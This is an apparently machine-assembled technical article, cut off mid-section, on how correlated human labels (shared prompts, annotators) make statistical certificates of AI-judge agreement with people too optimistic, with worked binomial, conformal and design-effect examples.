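# Hidden dependence in human-labeled calibration sets for AI judges

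## How an AI judge's agreement with people is certified, and what the proof assumes

An AI judge is a language model that grades or compares the outputs of other models in place of a person. Researchers and companies use AI judges to rank chatbots and to supply the preferences used to train newer models, because paying people to read a million pairs of answers would be too expensive. The judge usually makes pairwise comparisons, in which it receives a question and two candidate answers and returns the answer it rates higher. Its agreement with people is the share of a sample of these comparisons on which it chooses the same answer as a human annotator.

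An AI judge's measured agreement with people on a sample may be partly luck, so statisticians have developed procedures that attach a certificate to the figure. A typical certificate states that the judge agrees with people on at least 85% of the cases it decides, and the procedure issues a false certificate at most one time in ten. The procedure uses a calibration set of human-labeled items both to choose the judge's confidence threshold and to compute the certificate. The computation treats each label as independent evidence, but in practice several labels may concern the same prompt, one annotator may have supplied hundreds of them, and the same text may appear twice. The certified figure can then be too high even when deployment data look exactly like calibration data. In the main certificate described below, this error enters at a single line of the proof.

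### Judging with the option to abstain

*Trust or Escalate* (Jung, Brahman and Choi, 2024) addresses the problem that even strong judges agree with people less often than one would like. When GPT-4 had to decide every comparison in a sample from Chatbot Arena, where members of the public vote between two chatbots' answers, it matched the human choice 77.8% of the time. The paper proposes selective evaluation, in which the judge decides only the items where its confidence passes a threshold λ and abstains on the rest, which then go to a stronger judge or a person. Raising λ usually raises agreement on the decided items, but it lowers the judge's coverage, which is the share of items it decides, or at best leaves it unchanged.

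Almost any number can serve as the confidence score without invalidating the certificate, but a poor score lowers coverage because the judge must abstain more often before the remaining verdicts are good enough. Jung and colleagues found that the probability a model assigns to its own verdict badly overstates agreement. Their alternative prompts the judge several times, each time with a few example preferences from a different annotator, and averages the resulting probabilities. With five such simulated annotators, GPT-4-turbo's expected calibration error (the average gap between confidence and actual agreement) fell from 0.217 to 0.095 on AlpacaEval, a set of chatbot comparisons.

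The definition of the human verdict varies by dataset. Where several annotators labeled each item, as in the summarization data, Jung and colleagues took the majority choice. Chatbot Arena has only one person's choice per item, so the certificate there covers agreement with whichever person voted. They also collected three to five new labels on each of 600 Chatbot Arena items. The majority's share of the labels averaged 90.2% on items the judge decided and 81.5% on items where it abstained, so the judge tends to abstain on items where people disagree more.

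### The binomial certificate

Suppose an evaluator fixes a threshold λ before looking at any labels, and the judge decides n(λ) of the calibration items. Each decided item has a disagreement indicator, which is 1 if the judge's verdict differs from the human label and 0 if it matches. The average of these indicators is the observed disagreement rate. The certificate needs an upper bound on the true disagreement rate R(λ), which is the probability that judge and human differ on a future item that the judge decides.

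The bound rests on an assumption with a long name. Items are independent and identically distributed (i.i.d.) if they all come from the same probability distribution and knowing some of them gives no information about the others. Under that assumption the number of disagreements, k, behaves like the number of heads in n(λ) tosses of a biased coin whose chance of heads is R(λ). In other words, k has a binomial distribution. For any candidate value R one can then compute the chance of seeing k disagreements or fewer. High candidate values make a low count very unlikely. The evaluator discards every value for which that chance falls below a chosen error level δ, and the upper bound is the edge of what remains:

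R⁺(λ) = the largest R for which P(Bin(n(λ), R) ≤ k) ≥ δ

The threshold passes if R⁺(λ) is at most α, the disagreement rate the evaluator will tolerate. *Distribution-Free, Risk-Controlling Prediction Sets* (Bates, Angelopoulos and colleagues, 2021) recommends this exact bound whenever the loss is zero or one, because it is tighter than the general-purpose inequalities that cover other losses.

So far the threshold λ has been fixed in advance. In practice, the evaluator wants the loosest threshold that passes, because it gives the most coverage, but testing many thresholds makes it more likely that one passes by luck. The Bonferroni correction is a crude fix that divides δ by the number of thresholds, which makes each test very hard to pass when there are a thousand of them. Jung and colleagues instead use fixed-sequence testing. The evaluator orders the thresholds from strict to loose without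 consulting the calibration labels, tests each one at the full level δ, stops at the first failure, and keeps the last threshold that passed.

This procedure needs no correction for the number of tests. *Learn then Test* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2022) gives the general argument. A threshold is unsafe if its true disagreement rate exceeds α. The procedure can select an unsafe threshold only if the first unsafe one in the sequence passes its test, which happens with probability at most δ, however many thresholds follow. The argument holds for any ordering fixed in advance, although a bad ordering stops the search early and reduces coverage. Strict-to-loose is a sensible choice for judges because disagreement tends to rise as λ falls.

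At the strictest thresholds, the judge may decide too few items to pass the test. With α = 0.15 and δ = 0.1, it needs at least fifteen decided items even if it agrees with people on all of them, because 0.85¹⁴ (0.103) is above δ and 0.85¹⁵ (0.087) is below it. A sequence that starts too strictly would therefore stop at its first step. In their experiment with a classifier that may abstain, Angelopoulos and colleagues left out every threshold with fewer than 25 decided items.

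The statement that comes out at the end has two layers of probability:

With probability at least 1 − δ, P(judge agrees with human | judge decides) ≥ 1 − α.

The inner probability is over future items, and the outer one is over the draw of the calibration set. This is a high-probability guarantee, meaning that with probability at least 1 − δ, the calibration set yields a threshold whose true disagreement rate is at most α. If many evaluators each collected fresh labels and ran the procedure, at most a fraction δ of them would get a threshold with a higher rate.

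### Three hundred decided items

Suppose the target agreement is 85% (α = 0.15), δ = 0.1, and the judge decides 300 calibration items at some threshold. Jung and colleagues calibrated on 500 Chatbot Arena labels, so 300 is realistic for a judge that decides 60% of them.

How many disagreements may the 300 items contain? At a true rate of exactly 15%, the expected number is 45, with a standard deviation of √(300 × 0.15 × 0.85), or about 6.2. Sampling luck alone will often produce 42 or 48. The test asks for a count so low that luck is a poor explanation of it, and the exact calculation adds up the binomial probabilities from zero:

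P(Bin(300, 0.15) ≤ 36) = 0.082

P(Bin(300, 0.15) ≤ 37) = 0.111

With 36 disagreements, the chance is below 0.1 and the upper bound R⁺ is about 14.8%, so the threshold passes. With 37, R⁺ rises to about 15.1%, which exceeds the 15% tolerance, and the threshold fails. The judge therefore needs an observed agreement of at least 88% on these 300 items to be certified at 85%. The three-point difference allows for sampling error, and its size depends on how much the number of disagreements among 300 items can vary by chance. If that number varies more than the binomial formula implies, a three-point allowance is too small.

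Jung and colleagues also chain several judges into a cascade, in which a cheap model decides the items it can and passes the rest to a more expensive one. Each judge has its own threshold and its own share of the allowed error probability δ. With three judges and an overall δ of 0.1, each judge's test is run at level 0.033, which lowers the limit on 300 decided items from 36 disagreements to 33. The stricter level comes from a union bound (the chance that at least one of three things goes wrong is at most the sum of their separate chances), which holds even if the three failures are dependent. The bound does not correct for dependence between items within a single judge's test.

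### SCOPE and control on average

High-probability guarantees reduce coverage because the judge has to beat its target by a margin. *SCOPE* (Badshah, Emami and Sajjad, 2026) proposed a criterion that reduces coverage less. Its judge compares the two answers in both orders, averages the two preference probabilities, and turns the average into an uncertainty score that is highest when the judge is evenly split. If a judge favors whichever answer comes first, its preference changes with the order, which raises its uncertainty. The judge decides an item when the uncertainty is at or below a threshold.

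To choose the threshold, Badshah and colleagues keep a running account over the decided calibration items. Each agreement contributes −α and each disagreement contributes 1 − α. A threshold is acceptable if the total is −1 or lower:

sum over decided items of (disagreement indicator − α) ≤ −1

They choose the acceptable threshold with the greatest coverage, even if some stricter threshold fails the condition. Fixed-sequence testing would have stopped at that failure.

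In the example the sum is simply k − 45, so the condition allows up to 44 disagreements where the binomial test allows 36.

| Disagreements among 300 | Observed agreement | Chance of so few at a true rate of 15% | Binomial test, δ = 0.1 | SCOPE sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 36 | 88.0% | 0.082 | passes | −9, passes |
| 37 | 87.7% | 0.111 | fails | −8, passes |
| 44 | 85.3% | 0.475 | fails | −1, passes |
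| 45 | 85.0% | 0.540 | fails | 0, fails |

Allowing the extra eight disagreements increases coverage but weakens the guarantee. Badshah and colleagues claim a marginal guarantee, meaning that the error rate among decided items is at most α on average over random calibration sets and test items. Some calibration sets will yield a threshold that is too loose, and others one that is too strict. The evaluator has only one calibration set, and a marginal guarantee does not bound the chance that this set yields a threshold that is too loose.

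The stated assumption, exchangeability, is also weaker. A sequence of items is exchangeable if reordering the items does not change their joint distribution. Independent draws from one distribution are always exchangeable, but exchangeable items need not be independent. For example, cards dealt from a shuffled deck are exchangeable because every order is equally likely, but they are not independent because drawing an ace first makes an ace on the second card less likely.

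Bates and colleagues describe a simple case in which exchangeability alone is enough for an average guarantee. A model returns a set of possible answers, which grows as a threshold is raised. Each calibration item's score is the smallest threshold at which its set contains the right answer. The procedure sets the threshold near the (1 − α) quantile of those scores, with a small correction for the finite sample. If a new item is exchangeable with the n calibration items, its score is equally likely to have any rank among the n + 1 scores, so the chance that it lies above the threshold is at most α. The argument doesn't use a binomial formula or a variance.

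The proof for SCOPE is meant to extend this reasoning to the error rate among decided items, which is harder because loosening the threshold can move that rate in either direction. Exchangeability of the n calibration items and one future item is supposed to imply that the future item's expected contribution to the account equals the expected average contribution of all n + 1 items. The calibration items together contribute at most −1, and the future item can add at most 1 − α, so the total stays below zero. A negative expected contribution is equivalent to an error rate below α.

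The exchangeability step requires the threshold to stay the same when the future item is swapped with a calibration item, but SCOPE computes its threshold from the n calibration items only, so such a swap can change it. Badshah and colleagues justify the step by pointing out that the threshold does not depend on the order of the calibration items, which covers only swaps among those items. For example, if a judge's uncertainty score carries no information and the judge disagrees with people on 16% of items, independently each time, its true error rate among decided items is 16% at every threshold. On a test of 300 decided items, this judge still meets the SCOPE condition about three times in ten, and each time its error rate on future decided items is 16%. Abstaining after the other calibration sets does not bring the average over decided items down to 15%. The binomial test at the same threshold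 would pass this judge about 3% of the time, within its allowance of 10%.

SCOPE's guarantee is therefore better treated as a claim than as an established theorem, although the average error in its experiments did stay just under the target. The problem's size depends on how informative the score is. Some strict thresholds are truly safe for a judge whose errors are concentrated among its uncertain verdicts, but none are for the uninformative judge in the example.

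### Which lines carry the assumptions

The proof of the binomial certificate uses the i.i.d. assumption at one point. Jung and colleagues begin it by noting that the number of disagreements at a given threshold λ is a binomial random variable with n(λ) trials and success probability R(λ). This requires that every decided item have the same chance of a disagreement and that the items be independent. The first condition fixes the expected number of disagreements, and both are needed to fix the spread around it.

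The remaining steps do not require independence between items. Algebra turns the binomial probabilities into an upper bound, which falls below the true rate only when the count lands in the lowest δ of its distribution. Fixed-sequence testing relies on logic about which test has to fail, so it tolerates any amount of dependence between the tests at different thresholds. This tolerance is necessary because the items that pass at λ = 0.9 also pass at λ = 0.8, which makes the two results closely related. Angelopoulos and colleagues state explicitly that their procedures allow for such dependence. That allowance covers only dependence between thresholds that share data, and the validity of each separate test still depends on the items being i.i.d.

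If someone replaced the binomial calculation with an upper bound on the true disagreement rate that holds even when items are related, the rest of the method could stay the same.

Exchangeability is too weak to support the binomial line. Suppose a coin toss decides which of two annotators labels the entire calibration set. The judge disagrees with one on 10% of items and with the other on 22%. Deployment will involve both equally, so the true disagreement rate is 16%. Before the toss, every ordering of the 300 labels is equally likely, so the labels are exchangeable. But they are far from independent, because a run of early disagreements reveals which annotator was chosen. If the coin picks the annotator with the 10% rate, the expected number of disagreements is 30 and the judge passes about nine times in ten. If it picks the other, the judge almost never passes. Overall, the judge is certified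 at 85% agreement about 45% of the time, even though its true agreement is 84% and the stated error level is 10%.

The proof of an average guarantee of the kind Bates and colleagues establish uses exchangeability when it ranks the items, because the new item must be as likely as any calibration item to hold a given position. All n + 1 items must therefore be exchangeable, including the new one. This is easy to overlook because an evaluator can make any calibration file exchangeable within itself by shuffling its rows. Suppose the file contains five answers to each of sixty prompts. Shuffling does not make a deployment item with a new prompt exchangeable with those rows, since each calibration item shares its prompt with four others in the file and the new item shares its prompt with none.

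### Dependence is not distribution shift

The i.i.d. assumption combines two requirements that fail in different ways. Calibration items must come from the same source as future data ("identically distributed"), and they must not depend on one another ("independent"). Discussions of what might break a judge's certificate mostly concern the source. Badshah and colleagues name shifts between benchmarks, variations in prompts and strategic behavior by the models under evaluation as threats to their exchangeability assumption. Jung and colleagues tested one such shift by dividing Chatbot Arena so that no model whose answers appeared in the calibration part also appeared in the test part. Agreement stayed at or above its target in more than 90% of runs. That result is encouraging for anyone who calibrates a judge on today's models and deploys it on future ones, but the test did not examine what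 happens when calibration labels are related to each other.

Under a shift, the judge's disagreement rate in deployment differs from its rate on the calibration population, so the upper bound may be correct only for the calibration population, even if the labels are independent. Dependence within the calibration set does not change the disagreement rate. If the sixty prompts are a fair draw from the prompts that users will send, and the five answers to each are typical, then each calibration item is also a fair draw, and the observed disagreement rate is right on average. It is less precise than the binomial formula assumes, because chance variation averages out less over sixty prompts than it would over three hundred.

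Evaluators usually check for a change of source by comparing topics, answer lengths or confidence scores between calibration and deployment. These comparisons miss the dependence among clustered labels because the source hasn't changed. Detecting it requires identifiers that the comparisons leave out, such as which prompt an item came from, who labeled it and when.

If users have changed, more labels from the old source make an estimate of the wrong number more precise. If the labels are clustered, labeling more prompts from the same source brings the estimate closer to the truth. More answers to the same sixty prompts help only up to a limit, even though the binomial formula counts each one as a new independent observation.

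## How correlated labels inflate certified agreement

### One influence on every label

A single influence, such as one unusually strict annotator who labels everything, might affect every item in the calibration set and the next deployment item. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024), a textbook on rank-based calibration methods, includes an exercise with data of this kind, in which every value is normally distributed with mean 0 and variance σ² and every pair of values has covariance c. One can produce such data by drawing one shared number with variance c, drawing a separate number with variance σ² − c for each item, and adding the two. The order of the items makes no difference, so they are exchangeable. They are also correlated, because a high shared number raises all of them.

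Averaging does not remove the shared number. The average of n such values has variance

c + (σ² − c)/n

With σ² = 1 and c = 0.3, the variance of the average is 0.307 for a hundred values and 0.30007 for ten thousand, compared with 0.01 and 0.0001 if the values were independent. *Training-Conditional Coverage Bounds for Uniformly Stable Learning Algorithms* (2024) points out that i.i.d. data are ergodic as well as exchangeable, so the sample average approaches the population average as the sample grows. In the exercise, it approaches the shared number instead.

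A guarantee that holds on average does not require ergodicity. The rank argument that Bates and colleagues use still holds, because a shared number shifts all the scores by the same amount and does not change their ranks. The new item's score will therefore exceed a threshold near the 90% quantile of the calibration scores at most 10% of the time, on average over many draws of the shared number.

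The binomial bound can fail on such data, as it did when a coin toss picked one of two annotators to label the whole calibration set. Nearly all the certificates in that example were issued when the toss picked the annotator with whom the judge disagrees less often. Once the annotator is chosen, the labels are independent, and the bound correctly limits the judge's disagreement with that person. It is wrong only about the judge's average disagreement with the two annotators. The certificates are therefore true if the same annotator also supplies the human verdicts in deployment, but false if both annotators do.

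For this reason, *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* assumes i.i.d. data to prove how well a threshold from a single calibration set will perform. With exchangeability alone, the quantiles of the calibration scores need not approach those of the population, even as the number of scores grows.

### What counts as a new case

The coin toss shows that whether a certificate is true depends on which future cases it covers. For data with several observations on each subject, such as repeated measurements on patients, Dunn, Wasserman and Ramdas (2018), in *Distribution-Free Prediction Sets for Two-Layer Hierarchical Models*, distinguish predicting a new observation on a current subject from predicting an observation on a new subject. With AI judges, the subject can be either a prompt or an annotator, so "a new case" has three meanings that matter in practice.

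A company may keep a fixed list of sixty prompts and run every new version of its chatbot on them. The target is then the judge's disagreement rate on those sixty prompts. Some prompts are harder to judge than others, but this adds no sampling error because the same sixty will be used again. If each prompt has the same number of labels, the binomial test is somewhat stricter than it needs to be.

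Most judges will grade answers to questions nobody has asked before. The target is therefore the average disagreement rate over all prompts users might send, and the sixty calibration prompts are a sample of these. If the sample happens to contain too few hard prompts, collecting more answers to the same prompts will not correct this.

A certificate of agreement with "people" suggests that the target is agreement with a new annotator, averaged over everyone who might have supplied the label. If one annotator labels a thousand different prompts, the calibration set covers many prompts but only one person, so a better estimate of this target requires more annotators rather than more prompts.

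A deployed judge often faces new prompts and new annotators at once, in which case both kinds of clustering matter. The choice between the targets depends on the intended use and can't be made from the calibration data. Anglin (2026), in *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models*, asks researchers who classify texts written by several authors whether they will apply the classifier to texts outside those from which the labeled data came. If so, the uncertainty must reflect how few authors the sample contains; otherwise, it is harmless for the classifier to learn the habits of particular authors. The calculations in the rest of this section treat prompts as the clusters and assume that the new case has a new prompt, though the same algebra works for annotators.

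### What clustering costs an average guarantee

Split conformal prediction is the rank-based method with an average guarantee. A judge could use it to return a set of verdicts that contains the human's choice 90% of the time. A set with one verdict is a decision, and a set with both is an abstention. The probability that the set contains the human's choice is usually called coverage, but "capture rate" is clearer here because a judge's coverage already means the share of items it decides. An abstention counts as a capture because it includes both verdicts, so a 90% capture rate, unlike Jung and colleagues' certificate, does not bound disagreement among the decided items.

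The method gives higher scores to verdicts the judge rates less plausible. The evaluator scores the verdicts people gave on the n calibration items and sets the threshold T to the score whose rank, counting from the lowest, is (1 − α)(n + 1), rounded up. For a future item, the set contains every verdict that scores T or lower.

Now let the n items consist of K prompts with m items each, and let the new item have a new prompt. Ordinary exchangeability fails, as Dunn and colleagues note, but a weaker condition may hold. Lee, Barber and Willett (2023), in *Distribution-free inference with hierarchical data*, define hierarchical exchangeability, under which one can reorder the clusters, or the items within any cluster, without changing the joint distribution. This is a reasonable assumption if the prompts are a random sample and the answers to each prompt come from one source. It guarantees most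 of the capture rate, in four steps:

1. At least a share 1 − α of the calibration scores lie at or below T, by the choice of T.
2. Imagine that the new prompt also has m items, of which the new item is one. Even if all m score above T, the share at or below T among all K + 1 prompts is still at least (1 − α)K/(K + 1).
3. Let T* be the lowest cutoff at which the combined K + 1 prompts reach that share. T cannot be lower than T*.
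4. T* depends on all K + 1 prompts in the same way, so the new item is as likely as any other to fall at or below it. The probability that it does is at least (1 − α)K/(K + 1).

The capture rate for a new prompt is therefore at least

(1 − α)K/(K + 1) = (1 − α) − (1 − α)/(K + 1)

and clustering costs at most (1 − α)/(K + 1), whatever the correlation within prompts and however many items each prompt has. Lee and colleagues prove this bound for a method from Dunn and colleagues called Pooling CDFs, which averages the score distributions of the clusters and takes the 1 − α quantile of the result. When the clusters are equal in size, that average is simply the distribution of all the scores. The ordinary conformal threshold is never below its quantile, so the bound carries over.

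Suppose a calibration set has 15 prompts with 10 items each, all items from the same prompt have identical scores, and the target is 90%. The threshold is the score with rank 0.9 × 151 = 135.9, rounded up to 136. The thirteen lowest-scoring prompts account for ranks 1 to 130, so rank 136 belongs to the fourteenth. A new prompt is equally likely to take any of sixteen positions among the fifteen old ones, so its score is at or below the fourteenth with probability 14/16, or 87.5%. With only one item per prompt, the threshold would be the highest of the fifteen scores, and the probability would be 15/16, or 93.8%. The 135 additional labels lower the threshold without adding any information about new prompts.

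| Prompts, 10 items each | Guaranteed capture rate | Capture rate if scores within a prompt are identical |
|---|---|---|
| 11 | 82.5% | 83.3% |
| 15 | 84.4% | 87.5% |
| 30 | 87.1% | 90.3% |
| 60 | 88.5% | 90.2% |

The last column depends partly on how the rank rounds, which is why the result is slightly better with 30 prompts than with 60. With 11 prompts, the bound is nearly exact.

Identical scores are an extreme case, and milder correlation has a smaller effect. Lee and colleagues simulated Pooling CDFs with ten calibration clusters of two items and a correlation of one half between the errors in a cluster. The capture rate was 76.6% against a target of 80%. Twenty independent scores would give about the same rate, 16/21 or 76.2%, because Pooling CDFs uses the sixteenth of the twenty scores where ordinary conformal prediction uses the seventeenth. With fifty clusters of five, the simulated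 rate was 79.5%. The shortfall in these simulations therefore comes almost entirely from the missing finite-sample correction rather than from the correlation.

The bound requires clusters of equal size. Ordinary calibration gives each item the same weight, so a prompt with many items strongly influences the threshold, even though a new prompt is no more likely to resemble it than any other. Suppose one of ten prompts supplies 91 identical scores and the other nine supply one each. The threshold is the 91st-lowest of the 100 scores. At most nine scores can lie below the large prompt's, so the threshold is always that prompt's score. This amounts to calibrating on one prompt, so a new prompt's score falls at or below the threshold half the time. With ten equal clusters, the guarantee would have been 81.8%.

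Cluster size can also be related to difficulty. If users ask many versions of easy questions and few of hard ones, ordinary calibration fits a mixture that is easier than the average new prompt, and sampling more prompts the same way would not change this. Lee and colleagues' hierarchical conformal prediction avoids both problems by giving each cluster the same total weight.

### The average can hold while single calibration sets go astray

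With thirty prompts of ten identical scores, the average capture rate is 90.3%, so an evaluator who checks only the average would see nothing wrong. An evaluator with one calibration set also needs to know how far that set's capture rate can be from the average. For i.i.d. scores without ties, *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* shows that the capture rate from one random calibration set exactly follows a beta distribution, a standard family of distributions for quantities between 0 and 1, with parameters (1 − α)(n + 1) and α(n + 1) when the first is a whole number.

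With 300 independent scores and a 90% target, the capture rate has a standard deviation of about 1.7 percentage points across calibration sets, and fewer than 1% of sets give a rate below 85%. If the 300 scores instead come from thirty prompts with ten identical scores each, the threshold is the twenty-eighth of thirty distinct values. The average capture rate does not change, but the standard deviation triples to 5.2 points, and about 15% of calibration sets give a rate below 85%.

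A high-probability guarantee is a promise about exactly this spread, so clustering damages it much more than it damages an average guarantee.

### The design effect

For Jung and colleagues' certificate, the relevant spread is that of k, the number of disagreements among the n decided items. If R is the true disagreement rate, each item's disagreement indicator has variance R(1 − R). Suppose again that the items form K clusters of m, items from different clusters are independent, and any two indicators from the same cluster have correlation ρ.

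The variance of a sum is the sum of the variances plus the covariance of every ordered pair. Each cluster contains m(m − 1) ordered pairs, each with covariance ρR(1 − R), and pairs from different clusters add nothing. So

Var(k) = nR(1 − R) + Km(m − 1)ρR(1 − R) = nR(1 − R) × [1 + (m − 1)ρ]

The factor in square brackets is the design effect. Anglin traces it to Leslie Kish's 1965 work on surveys that sample whole neighborhoods and then interview several people in each. Dividing the item count by the design effect gives the effective sample size, the number of independent items that would have produced the same variance:

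effective sample size = n / [1 + (m − 1)ρ]

If items are independent once the cluster is known, the intraclass correlation ρ is also the variance of the clusters' true rates divided by the total variance of the observations, as *Can the buck always be passed to the highest level of clustering?* explains. When ρ is 0, the judge disagrees with people equally often on every prompt, and when ρ is 1, it disagrees on all the answers to a prompt or on none.

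As the number of labels per prompt, m, grows, the effective sample size approaches a limit of K/ρ. With 30 prompts and ρ = 0.3, that limit is 100. Ten labels per prompt give an effective sample size of 81, and twenty give 90. Collecting the second 300 labels on thirty new prompts instead would give an effective sample size of 162.

A small ρ can still matter when clusters are large. In a study of type-2 diabetes patients in British general practices, *Intra-cluster and inter-period correlation coefficients for cross-sectional cluster randomised controlled trials* reports an intraclass correlation of 0.032 for a standard measure of blood sugar. With 100 patients per practice, the design effect is 4.2. An annotator who labels hundreds of items forms a cluster at least this large.

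The correction can lower or raise the variance, depending on whether the target is agreement on the same prompts or on new ones. If the same prompts will return in deployment, the differences between them are no longer a source of error, and only the variation within prompts remains. The variance of k around its target is then the binomial variance multiplied by 1 − ρ. At ρ = 0.3 and m = 10, the variance for the same 300 labels is 0.7 times the binomial variance if the target is the same prompts, and 3.7 times if it is new ones.

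Clusters of unequal size make the design effect larger. If cluster j has m_j items and every item counts equally, the same algebra gives

design effect = 1 + ρ × [(Σ m_j²)/n − 1] = 1 + ρ × [(1 + CV²)m̄ − 1]

where m̄ is the mean cluster size and CV is the coefficient of variation, the standard deviation of the cluster sizes divided by their mean. *Design and analysis of trials with a partially nested design* describes an adjustment of this form for medical trials whose analysis weights all participants equally. Suppose 300 decided items come from fifteen prompts with 2 items each and fifteen with 18. The mean is still 10, but CV is 0.8, the design effect at ρ = 0.3 is 5.6 instead of 3.7, and the effective sample size is 53 instead of 81.

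Sources differ on whether this refinement is needed. Anglin, following Kish, considers the mean cluster size a reasonable approximation. *Methods for sample size determination in cluster randomized trials* says that using the mean understates the sample needed, and recommends an adjustment once CV exceeds 0.23. At that value, the refinement raises the design effect in this example only from 3.7 to about 3.9, so the choice matters little when cluster sizes are similar. It matters more for judges that abstain, because abstention can make cluster sizes vary widely. Even if each prompt starts with ten labels, a judge may decide all ten answers to an easy prompt and only one or two to a hard one.

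### Three hundred decided items from thirty prompts

In the earlier example, the binomial test passes a judge with at most 36 disagreements among 300 decided items. If the items are independent, a judge whose true disagreement rate is exactly 15% passes about 8% of the time. This is slightly below the permitted 10% because the cutoff must be a whole number of disagreements.

Now suppose the 300 items are ten answers to each of thirty prompts, with ρ = 0.3. The design effect is 1 + 9 × 0.3 = 3.7, so the effective sample size is 300/3.7, or about 81. The expected number of disagreements is still 45, but the standard deviation of the count grows from 6.2 to 11.9. The pass mark of 36 is now about 0.75 standard deviations below the expected count, instead of about 1.5. Under a normal approximation, the chance of passing is about 24%.

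The design effect determines the variance of the distribution but not its shape, so I checked the approximation with a beta-binomial model. This model draws a disagreement rate for each prompt from a beta distribution, then applies that rate independently to each answer to the prompt. A mean of 15% and ρ = 0.3 correspond to beta parameters of 0.35 and 1.98. With these parameters, the judge disagrees with people on fewer than 5% of answers for almost half the prompts, and on more than half the answers for about one prompt in twelve. Under this model the judge passes 24.6% of the time, so the approximation was good.

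In the extreme case, ρ = 1, each prompt contributes either ten disagreements or none, so the judge passes if it disagrees on at most three of the thirty prompts. With a 15% chance of disagreement on each prompt, it passes 32% of the time.

| ρ, with 30 prompts of 10 | Design effect | Effective sample size | Chance that a judge with 15% true disagreement passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 300 | 8% |
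| 0.05 | 1.45 | 207 | 12% |
| 0.1 | 1.9 | 158 | 16% |
| 0.3 | 3.7 | 81 | 25% |
| 1 | 10 | 30 | 32% |

These percentages are calculated from assumed values of ρ, and no known study has measured how often clustering produces false certificates for real judges. But they show that the stated error level can be wrong by a factor of two or three even when the data source stays the same.

In a full search over thresholds, fixed-sequence testing relies on the first unsafe threshold passing at most 10% of the time. With the clustering described here, that threshold passes about 25% of the time if its disagreement rate is just above 15%. The overall chance of a false certificate may be somewhat lower, since all the stricter thresholds must pass too.

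Jung and colleagues also tried a baseline that ignores sampling error and picks the loosest threshold at which observed disagreement is below the tolerance. On Chatbot Arena, with GPT-4 as the judge and an 85% target, it met the target in 54.4% of runs. Clustering makes the certificate's margin for sampling error too narrow for the actual error, whereas this baseline has no margin at all.

Simulations of related problems agree with the formula. Anglin simulated a text classifier that was correct 90% of the time on average but did better with some authors than others, which gave an intraclass correlation of about 0.1. This is similar to the AI judge setting because the correlation is in whether machine and human agree. With about three texts per author, 95% bootstrap intervals (computed by resampling the data) that ignored authorship contained the true rate only about 92% of the time, as a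 design effect of 1.2 predicts. With thirty texts per author, the design effect is 4.2, and such intervals would contain the true rate about 66% of the time under a normal approximation.

In *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) used a beta-binomial model to simulate benchmarks that ask several questions about each passage of text. They tested several intervals, including the Clopper–Pearson interval, whose upper limit is the same binomial bound that Jung and colleagues use. This interval is normally too cautious, but on clustered questions its coverage fell below the stated confidence level, as did that of the other intervals that assume independence. The simulated clustering was strong, with ρ equal to 0.5 at the model's average setting, so the result shows that an exact binomial formula gives no protection against dependence, but not how large the problem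 is in a typical benchmark.

### More false certificates, but no constant bias

Some calibration sets contain too many easy prompts, which makes a judge look better than it is, and others contain too many hard ones, which makes it look worse. Correlation makes both kinds of error larger. The beta-binomial calculation below applies the same test to judges of different quality.

| True agreement | Chance of a certificate, 300 independent items | Chance of a certificate, 30 prompts of 10 with ρ = 0.3 |
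|---|---|---|
| 90% | 89% | 75% |
| 85% | 8% | 25% |
| 82% | 0.3% | 8% |

When labels are clustered, a judge that meets the agreement target is less likely to be certified, because an unlucky set of hard prompts can push it over the limit. A judge that misses the target by three points passes about once in twelve attempts, compared with about once in three hundred without clustering. The further a judge's true agreement falls below the target, the more clustering multiplies its chance of passing.

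Certified figures are nevertheless too high as a group. Evaluators publish a certificate when a judge passes the test, which is more likely when the prompts happen to be easy. Most certified judges near the limit therefore had lucky calibration sets. The binomial formula allows for the chance variation of 300 independent draws, but the variation in this example is larger, closer to that of 81.

### Which correlation counts

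The ρ in these formulas is the correlation between disagreement indicators among the items that the judge decides, not the correlation between the human labels. The two can be very different, so an evaluator who checks only the labels for clustering can reach the wrong conclusion in either direction. Suppose that for each prompt one model always gives the better answer, so all ten labels favor it. If the judge errs at random on 15% of items, whatever the prompt, the labels are perfectly correlated within prompts but the disagreements are uncorrelated, and the binomial certificate is valid. Now suppose the evaluator randomizes which answer comes first, so the labels "first" and "second" are effectively random within every prompt. If the judge does badly on all poetry prompts, the labels are uncorrelated but the disagreements are strongly correlated.

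The threshold also affects the correlation, because it determines which items the judge decides. Suppose two thirds of prompts are factual, with 5% disagreement, and one third are creative, with 35%. If the judge decides everything, its disagreement rate is 15% and ρ is about 0.16, so the design effect with ten items per prompt is 2.4. At a stricter threshold, the judge might abstain on all the creative prompts. The remaining items have the same 5% disagreement rate on every prompt, so ρ is zero and the binomial formula is correct. In this example, the correlation appears only as the threshold loosens, so an estimate of ρ from the strictest thresholds would miss it. Loosening the threshold also brings the disagreement rate closer to the tolerance, where a false certificate is most likely.

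Cluster sizes change with the threshold too. At ρ = 0.3, the design effect is 1.6 for a judge that decides three answers per prompt and 3.7 for one that decides all ten. In a cascade, each later judge decides only items that the earlier ones passed on, which may come disproportionately from a few difficult prompts. An evaluator would therefore need a separate design effect for each judge at each threshold.

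Borrowing a value of ρ from elsewhere is risky. *How should a cluster randomized trial be analyzed?* notes that for outcomes with only two values, such as agree or disagree, ρ depends on how common the outcome is. A value measured for a judge with 25% disagreement may not suit one with 10%, even on the same prompts. The design effect above also requires the version of ρ that describes the zeros and ones themselves, rather than the version that describes an unobserved continuous tendency in a logistic model. In the British diabetes data, the logistic version was much larger for clinical events, so using it in the formula would overstate the loss of information.

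The remaining option is to estimate ρ from the calibration set, but that estimate is often very imprecise when there are few clusters. With thirty prompts, it can easily fall well below a true ρ of 0.3. This is especially likely if the set happens to contain none of the prompts on which the judge nearly always disagrees with people, which is also when the judge is most likely to pass.

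## Several outputs for the same prompt

The cheapest way to build a calibration set is to write one list of prompts, have several models answer each one, and ask people to compare the answers. Each prompt then supplies many labels, and anything about the prompt that misleads the judge can affect its agreement with all of them.

### Why a judge's errors gather on certain prompts

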